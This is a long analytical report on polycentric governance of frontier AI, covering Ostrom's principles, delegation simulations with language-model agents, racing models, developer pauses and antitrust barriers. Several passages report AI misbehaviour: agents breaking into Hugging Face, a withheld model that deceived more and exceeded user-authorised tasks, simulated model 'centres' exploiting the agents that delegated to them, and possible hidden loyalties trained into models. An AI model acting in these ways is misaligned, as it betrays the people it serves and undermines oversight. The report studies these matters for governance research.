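**Penalties.** Three Indian communities in one study had rules for graduated penalties, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest successfully. Penalties for AI developers also have to be large enough to deter violations. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would gain $200 million by skipping a required test, and has a 25% chance of being caught. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would cost it $250,000 on average. The European Union's maximum for makers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover, would cost it $375 million on average, which is more than it would gain. A warning might be enough for a first late report, but publishing dangerous weights should be penalised the first time, because there may not be a second offence to punish.

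*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles inside companies, as rules that change the incentives of AI agents and the people who work with them. The principles should be easier to apply there, because a company can decide which agents take part, record what they do and restrict any that break a rule. The approach helps an agent serve the company's goals, but it cannot ensure that those goals are good for anyone else.

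Irrigation communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in local courts more than a century ago. Frontier AI has no comparable forum for disputes. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War went to two federal courts, which gave opposite answers after more than five months. OpenAI's dispute with its dismissed researchers had no outside arbitrator. A standing tribunal with technically trained judges could hear disputes over access, secrecy and test results within weeks.

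**The right to organise.** Developers that agreed to delay a dangerous type of model might face a competition lawsuit, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Governments could protect narrow safety agreements while still forbidding deals on prices or wages. The September ruling against Anthropic is another obstacle, since a supplier can lose government work for enforcing its own limits.

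**Nesting.** Companies fall under state and national law, and European countries also share common rules. Above that level there are networks and declarations, but no authority that could settle a dispute between the United States and China. The evidence for this principle is weak, but a village forest rarely endangers people on another continent, so nesting may matter more for AI.

### Where the comparison with water and forests breaks down

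Polycentric systems learn by trial and error, which works only if people can survive the errors. If one town's water policy fails, other towns can avoid repeating it. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster from which the world could not recover. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If learning from one another's minor accidents lets each developer halve its risk every year, the figure falls to about 18%. About half of that remaining risk falls in the first year, before they have had time to learn anything.

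The example exaggerates the difficulty if small accidents give good warning of large ones. OpenAI's agents did real but limited harm when they broke into Hugging Face, and METR's published report let every other developer learn from the incident. Requiring developers to report such incidents quickly is therefore one of the most useful things a polycentric system can do, though it will help less against a danger that first appears at full scale.

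The people harmed may also be outsiders. Cox and colleagues counted a community as successful if it looked after its own resource. By that standard, a group of fishing villages could succeed while dumping waste in the next bay. Frontier developers could similarly follow rules they wrote themselves and agree to accept a level of risk that the rest of the world would reject. Their cooperation would make the problem worse, because no member would have a reason to complain.

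The cost of entry is another difficulty. An ordinary town can start a small police force or a water association, but a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies and governments can build one. Oversight is much cheaper. A few dozen skilled people can set up a useful evaluation group if they can get access to the models. A law that guaranteed qualified evaluators this access would therefore do more to create new centres than a subsidy for one more developer, and it would not add another copy of the weights to protect.

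### Holding AI resources in common

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proposes a third way to govern AI, alongside private ownership and state regulation, in which the people who produce and depend on a resource manage it together. The article divides AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. It then classifies institutions by which of Ostrom's eight functions they perform in each layer, which gives forty possible combinations of layer and function. Examples include data cooperatives, which members own much as they would a credit union, and EuroHPC, a European programme that pools public supercomputers.

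Unlike catching fish, copying data or weights leaves the original intact, which is an objection to treating them as a similar shared resource. Garrido-Merchán replies that people's capacity to maintain them is still limited. Somebody has to document a dataset, check its quality, host it and defend its licence, and people who only download it don't help with this work. The argument is convincing for a shared dataset or a set of safety tests, but less so for dangerous weights, where the worry is misuse by someone who needs no further help from the community.

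The clearest example of a common model is BLOOM, which the BigScience project released in 2022. More than a thousand researchers took part, using a French public supercomputer. BLOOM's licence forbids certain harmful uses, but the project could not monitor everyone who downloaded the model. The researchers also depended on a grant of computing time, and a frontier model today needs far more. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges this limit on computing, along with free-riding and "openwashing", in which a company calls its AI open while keeping control of its important parts.

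Common ownership therefore suits evaluation better than it suits frontier models. Universities, nonprofits and governments could jointly maintain a set of tests, keep the most sensitive ones secret, and admit only members who contribute. No developer would then control the tests used to judge its own model. The members would still need a rule for expelling anyone who leaked the secret tests, because a developer could then train its next model to pass them.

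### Counting AI systems as a fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish five kinds of power that their four actors, including AI systems, can hold: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Epistemic power concerns what people can know, and narrative power concerns the stories they use to understand events. The list is useful because a law might limit one kind of power and overlook the others. For instance, a rule against monopoly prices would do little about a single model that most voters consulted before an election.

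The article's main complaint is that lawmakers treat AI by analogy with older things. Data protection law, product safety law and rules for online platforms each cover part of it. American regulators had similar trouble with cryptocurrency, which counts as property for tax purposes, a commodity for one regulator and sometimes a security for another. The article argues that the result for AI is an incoherent patchwork with no shared account of who is responsible for what. In Pahl-Wostl and Knieper's terms, the article describes fragmentation, and the remedy is better coordination between the existing authorities, which does not obviously require a fourth actor.

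Ostrom's principles also fit badly if an AI system is treated as a member of the community. The pumpers of the West Basin could own property, make promises, pay charges and lose their rights if they cheated. A model cannot pay a fine, and penalizing it might let its developer escape a penalty. States and companies are artificial actors too, as the article points out, but it took a long time to establish in law who answers for them and which assets a court can seize. A model also has no single location or boundary, since thousands of copies may be working for opposing sides at once.

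The article is more convincing when it says existing law often assumes a human decision-maker. Courts review an agency's decision by examining the reasons officials give, which works poorly when a model made the decision and the official only approved it. Legislators can deal with this without giving the model its own legal status. They could require a named official or company to answer for each important use of an AI system, keep a record of what the system did, and pay for any harm the system causes.

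The federal and polycentric order in *The Digital Gorilla* also presupposes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and the paper leaves other political systems to a separate inquiry. This is a large gap for frontier AI, because a Chinese developer may affect Americans as much as a Californian one does but does not answer to American courts, auditors or voters.

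## How the size of an authority affects its accountability

Much of the case for having many centres depends on exit: leaving one authority or supplier for another, or credibly threatening to. A centre that can lose members has a reason to treat them well. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) argue in *The Delegation Dilemma* that the threat of exit weakens as a centre grows.

Suppose the members of a farming cooperative, including its manager, split a fixed machinery bill of $30,000 equally. In a cooperative of three, the manager's share rises from $10,000 to $15,000 if one farmer leaves. In a cooperative of 30, it rises from $1,000 to about $1,034. Everyone pays less in the larger cooperative, but its manager also loses little if he cheats a farmer and the farmer leaves.

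### From three members to seven

In the model, each agent either stays independent or joins a group of *m* agents. One member of the group, the centre, makes the decisions, and the others are its delegates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Fixed cost that each group pays every round and shares equally | 1 |
| ℓ | What a delegate loses each round by giving up control | 0.6 |
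| *d* | What the centre takes each round from a delegate it exploits | 0.4 |
| δ | Chance that the game continues after each round | 0.99 |
| *L* | Number of rounds before anyone can leave | 5 |
| α | Chance that an exploited delegate notices and leaves at the next opportunity | 1 |

An independent agent bears all of κ, while a delegate with an honest centre bears κ/*m* plus the loss ℓ. Joining is worthwhile if the reduction, κ − κ/*m*, is at least ℓ, so *m* must be at least κ/(κ − ℓ). In the worked case this minimum is 2.5, so the smallest group worth joining has three members.

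The upper limit depends on what a centre gains and loses by exploiting one delegate. It gains *d* in each of the *L* rounds. Allowing for the chance that the game ends early, this is worth *d*(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ), or 1.96. If the delegate then leaves for good, the centre's share of the cost rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), an increase of κ/[*m*(*m* − 1)] in every later round. The expected loss is αδᴸκ/[*m*(*m* − 1)(1 − δ)]. Honesty pays as long as this loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to:

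*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [*d*(1 − δᴸ)]

The right-hand side is about 48.5, so a group of seven meets the condition (7 × 6 = 42) but a group of eight does not (8 × 7 = 56).

| Group size | Delegate's gain per round from joining an honest group | Centre's gain from exploiting one delegate | Centre's loss if that delegate leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.96 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
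| 7 | 0.26 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

If 30 agents all want to belong to groups of between three and seven, they need at least five centres and at most ten. A single centre for all 30 would take the fewest resources to run, but the threat of one member leaving would not deter it from exploiting its members. That threat does deter a centre within the size limit, even from exploiting several members at once, because each departure makes the next one more damaging to the centre.

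Larger groups can still survive. A delegate in a group of 30 who was exploited half the time would bear costs of about 0.83 a round, compared with 1 for an independent agent. People may therefore have good reason to stay with a centre that cheats them, so a large membership is poor evidence that a centre is accountable.

The limit also falls from seven members to four if half of exploited delegates notice and half of those leave (α = 0.25). A lock-in of 20 rounds reduces the limit to three, while a lock-in of one round raises it to 16. If a delegate loses 0.9 by giving up control, the smallest group worth joining has ten members, so no size is both attractive and accountable. An experiment with Chilean fishers, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite, gives some support for the role of detection. The fishers often formed one coalition of everybody when monitoring was cheap, and many much smaller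 ones when there was no monitoring.

### Thirty language-model agents

The formulas show which group sizes could work, but not whether anyone would settle on them. To find out, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They told every agent to maximise its own total payoff. The prompts called exploitation "alternative treatment", so the wording did not itself suggest that exploitation was wrong.

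The simulations came in five pairs. One simulation in each pair began with a randomly chosen agent as the centre of a group containing everybody, and the other began with all the agents independent before one volunteer became the first centre. Each simulation ran for 20 periods of five rounds. Between periods, exploited delegates had to leave, other delegates could leave, centres could resign, and free agents could join a group or offer to lead a new one.

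| Result | Centralised start | Decentralised start |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of that size | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of delegates' time spent exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several viable centres existed in 117 of the 200 periods, and in at least one period of every simulation, but the arrangement never became stable. Agents moved towards large groups, one of which reached 14 members, to save on costs. The centres exploited them, the victims left, and new groups formed.

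The centres took nearly all the benefit. In four of the five simulations with a centralised start, they took more than all of it, so delegates as a whole would have been better off alone, whereas delegates came out slightly ahead in all five with a decentralised start. Five pairs are too few to estimate the difference reliably, and all used the same costs and the same model. Still, the results suggest that an early concentration of authority can keep harming members after they are free to leave.

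### Why leaving did so little

According to the formula, a centre with three to seven members should never exploit anyone. But Luna began new exploitation in about 21% of its decisions in groups of that size, even though every victim noticed and left. The main reason is probably that the formula assumes nobody replaces a member who leaves. In the simulations, other agents could join immediately, and former delegates had a 50% chance of being allowed to rejoin before each later choice.

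A centre has much less to lose from exploitation if it can replace members who leave. If a centre with seven members fills the empty place after one period, it loses only 0.11 from the departure and gains 1.96 from the exploitation. Under that assumption, only a group of two would be honest, and a group that small is not worth joining.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave the decisions Luna had faced to GPT-6 Sol, a more capable OpenAI model, with the same history and options but without Luna's answers. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5% of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2%. They differed much more in how they used the position, with Sol choosing to exploit somebody new in 41.8% of 1,988 decisions about exploitation and Luna in 31.8%. The gap was much wider in simulations with a decentralised start (44.3% against 28.1%) than in those with a centralised one (38.6% against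 36.4%). When Luna did exploit, it picked a larger share of the available delegates than Sol did, but Sol still chose more victims per decision on average.

The models' written explanations suggest why. In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, Luna wrote mostly about the higher costs it would bear after members left, while Sol wrote mostly about how soon others would replace them. These explanations do not prove what caused the decisions, but Sol's expectation was fairly accurate, because members of the simulated world often were replaceable. If more capable systems are better at noticing when a threat to leave is empty, exit will restrain them less. Two models from one company are weak evidence for such a trend, and nobody has yet run a simulation in which Sol agents live with the results of their own choices.

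### Many centres that behave alike

The number of centres matters less if they all behave the same way. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, where authority is spread over several centres, from behavioural diversity, where those centres decide differently in similar situations. A delegate gains nothing by leaving one exploitative centre for another, so a dissatisfied member needs at least one centre that behaves better. Uniform behaviour is not always a problem, because the centres could all be honest.

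Luna and Sol made the same choice about whether to exploit in 66% of cases, only 13 percentage points more than the 53% expected if each had chosen at random at its own overall rate. The comparison also doesn't show whether many centres run by the same model make the same choices at the same moment, which is what matters most for a country relying on one supplier.

Models from different companies can fail together too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Three auditors using those models would offer much less protection than three independent ones, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. However, some of the correlation may come from the questions, since any three careful forecasters will all be wrong about a surprising event. *The Subjectivity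 of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite research on an "Artificial Hivemind", which found that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. This evidence is weaker than it first seemed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for that, and that different prompting reliably made the answers more varied. Similar metaphors about time are also little evidence of whether two models would abuse power in the same circumstances. Regulators could test that directly by giving competing models the same decisions, as the Luna and Sol comparison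 did.

### Leaving an AI developer

The link between size and accountability does not apply neatly to companies. In the model, a member is valuable to the centre only because it pays part of a fixed cost. A customer who brings in $1 million of profit a year is worth that much to a developer whether it has ten customers or ten thousand, so growth alone does not make that customer cheaper to lose. The model fits better where members share costs, for example if several governments split the cost of a national-security AI model and let one of them run it.

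A customer's size affects whether its departure could threaten the company as a whole. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that Anthropic's two largest customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%. Almost half of sales went through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, so those two companies have far more influence over Anthropic than an ordinary customer does.

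Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). But the company has increasingly offered discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel. In the model's terms, these customers accept a longer lock-in for a lower cost, and so give up some of their power to punish bad treatment.

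Individuals seem able to switch between chatbots easily. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of mostly tech-savvy people, 82% of 170 active chatbot users used at least two services. Firms look less flexible. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more firms were trying several models, but that most still did the bulk of their work with one. It also found frequent turnover among the leading models, which gives dissatisfied firms alternatives.

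New customers can make up for lost ones, as in the simulations. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 1,300% more than a year earlier. Its agreement with the Department of War had been worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of that half-year's revenue. While demand grows this fast, hardly any single customer can hurt a leading developer by leaving.

A delegate in the simulations always knew when its centre was exploiting it, but a customer may never learn that a developer has misused its data or trained a hidden loyalty into a model. The agents also could not see how a centre had treated others, so a bad centre kept attracting newcomers. Publishing the results of outside investigations would help with both problems by telling current customers when to leave and warning prospective ones not to join.

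The Department of War's break with Anthropic shows how slowly even a powerful customer may leave. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by 10 September, more than six months after announcing the break, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems, and news that the department had stopped using Claude came only in October, according to 정 (2026), in *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. A small country without the department's money or its choice of American suppliers would presumably find leaving harder.

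Members can threaten a large centre more effectively by leaving together. With the figures from the worked case, a centre with 30 members would do better by being honest only if it expected at least 12 of them to leave permanently when it mistreated one. Anthropic may be quite exposed to a mass departure, since Kahn reports that it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of that even if its customers use little. Such a departure is difficult to arrange, for the same reasons that Weingast gave for why citizens struggle to resist a ruler.

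In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him, and it agreed to do so within days. The threat was strong because staff with scarce skills are hard to replace quickly, but the employees used it to defeat the body that was supposed to restrain the chief executive.

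Staff who would rather change a company than leave it need a say in its decisions, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", but they often have little. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust chooses most of the directors. The special shares for other employees carry votes only on limited matters.

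Exit also creates an incentive to give the departing party whatever it wants. The Department of War left over Anthropic's two contract limits, not over any abuse, so its departure gave other developers a reason to accept fewer limits. The people those limits protected were not party to the contract and had nothing to withdraw. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model leaves them out, since exploitation in it only moves wealth from a delegate to a centre. A developer could treat every customer honestly, keep them all, and still sell a system that endangers everybody else.

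## When divided authority fails to act together

Developers can all recognise a shared danger, want to avoid it, and still make it worse. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One Saturday that September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. By evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Two months later OpenAI released another flagship model.

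This may be a collective-action failure, an outcome worse for all that arises because each party does what is best for itself alone.

### Why careful developers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

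A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is hostility. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Five very hostile teams (*e* = 1) with μ = 2 are racing to build an AI, and none knows its own capability or anyone else's. If all five take full precautions, each has a 20% chance of winning and the AI will be safe, so the race is worth 0.2 to each team. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 25% and the race becomes worth 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225, to that team, so all five have an incentive to cut safety.

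Teams stop cutting precautions when a further small cut, ε, gains them nothing. Such a cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams stay at full safety. In the example, *s* is 0.4. Each team still has a 20% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now 60% and the race is worth only 0.08 to each, so all five would be better off if they had all kept their precautions.

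The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes every case in the table worse, and more hostility between teams makes most of them worse. Information about the teams' capabilities also adds to the danger, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. This happens because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to hurry.

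However, extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is seldom weak. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. The race may also be safer when teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own, if skill and hostility both matter little.

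### When holding back is the best reply

In this model, teams race only once, and a team gains by cutting safety even if it is certain that no other team will. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman disputed that picture of international competition in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would be as powerful as those who want to race believe, a race would also bring a serious risk of war and of losing control of the AI. A country that understood this would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did too, a situation they called a trust dilemma.

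Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to race to develop AI. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does best to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. But a country that believes it could control the AI, and values winning alone at 5 rather than 3, will race whatever the other does. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how likely leaders think their own project is to go wrong.

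Learning how capable a rival is may encourage a country to race, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but proof that the rival is keeping a promise makes it safer to hold back. An AI treaty would ideally let inspectors confirm that a country is complying without learning much about its capabilities.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states might also sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. If all states expect this, racing becomes less attractive. Deterrence works only if states can see what their rivals are building, and a mistaken attack could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

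### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had acted alone in delaying pretraining, the main training run, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

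The delay probably does much less to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days' postponement from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues while the training run waits, so its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

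Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of both.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
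|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

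A waiting period has more effect than delaying one training run because it applies to each new model. It still gains only a few months, since researchers can keep working with the slightly less capable previous model. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

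All the figures in the table come from one forecasting model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland describes the estimates for waiting periods as highly uncertain. The figures also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing its next model, the delay may be worth far more than three days.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access as employees. They could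 settle the matter if the company let them publish their findings.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

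OpenAI gave up a finished product because its own tests had found a fault, whereas Anthropic postponed training a model whose faults nobody could yet know. OpenAI's decision shows that a safety test can stop a release even in a close race. It is weaker evidence that a company will sacrifice its own interests, because customers would not want an AI agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A developer would have a much weaker commercial reason to shelve a model that pleased its customers but helped a few of them attack other people.

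A company can also shelve a release without slowing research. It can study the unreleased model, use it internally, or apply what it learned to the next one.

### Restricting findings about cryptography

A few days after Amodei's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI acted together on a narrower problem. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, passwords and private messages, and the companies had told the US government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce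 a pause.

Several things made this easier than a general slowdown. Only two companies had to agree, and both already had the findings. They knew what they had to protect, whereas there is no agreed definition of "slower" AI development. Keeping an attack secret costs little revenue because neither company could openly sell it. Both companies also depend on working encryption themselves. A government agency had asked for action, so neither company had to worry that raising the subject would look weak or improper.

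Limiting access leaves each company free to build its next model, so neither has much reason to cheat. A general slowdown would require both to give up what they compete over.

Even this limited restraint may not last long. Amodei writes in his essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so another developer may find the same weaknesses within a year. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because a single developer that thinks publication is harmless could reveal the weaknesses to everybody. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so if only it and two companies know about a weakness, the agency may be tempted to exploit the weakness rather than help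 everyone repair it.

### Finding a limit that rivals can check

A general slowdown needs a measure that competitors accept. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before any further training, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to go below a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of falling loss, and on 4 December Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

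Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think the limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a wider set of rules.

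In the race model, publishing capability data can be harmful by itself, because a leader who learns that a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. Kaplan and Pachocki have accepted that risk in the hope of making an agreement possible. If no agreement follows, the companies will know more about how close the race is and have nothing to restrain them.

### How competition law gets in the way

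Under American antitrust law, a company may delay its own model for any reason, but several companies that agree to delay theirs can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. By 21 September 2026, nine days after the heads of the leading developers publicly endorsed a slowdown, a lawsuit had been filed. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm their paying customers.

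Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If AI companies agreed to slow development and a court found that this had cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe $600 million. Even a weak case could lead the companies' lawyers to advise against safety talks with competitors.

Proposals to protect AI companies from antitrust law vary in breadth. Schnabel and Crane support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security risks (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026). Senators tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this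 request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

That suspicion is reasonable, because a company with the best model would gain from a rule that stopped anyone from training a better one, especially if it could keep selling its own. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

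In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. The Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

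Sharing test results or information about an attack probably needs no new antitrust exemption, since it does little to reduce competition. An agreement to stop training does need clear legal authority. Congress could allow one for a named danger and a fixed period, require a government official at every meeting, and give smaller developers a right to object. It would be better for Congress to set the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and a law would also bind a developer that refused to join an agreement. However, an American law or exemption would not bind developers in China.

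### Many international bodies and no common authority

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes to ask whether the world needs one international organisation for AI. A central body can have more political power, and it saves effort, which matters to small countries that cannot send experts to a dozen forums. But it may also be slow and brittle. Strict rules make countries less willing to join, so it may have to choose between strong commitments and wide membership.

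When there are many forums, a country can take its case to the most lenient one, but it can also bypass one that has stopped working. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate.

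Since then governments have added more institutions and forums. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue in 2025, and countries have held several AI summits. These can spread knowledge and help governments agree on terms, but none can inspect a frontier developer against its will or order it to stop. In July 2025 China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Two months later an American official told the UN that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

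In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on China. Amodei wants international coordination, but says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland reads him as believing that the United States could make the risks very small mostly by slowing down at home. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race,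 he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing.

Their underlying disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year is enough, a country with a year's lead can use it for safety work without anyone's consent, but if ten years are necessary, no realistic lead will be long enough.

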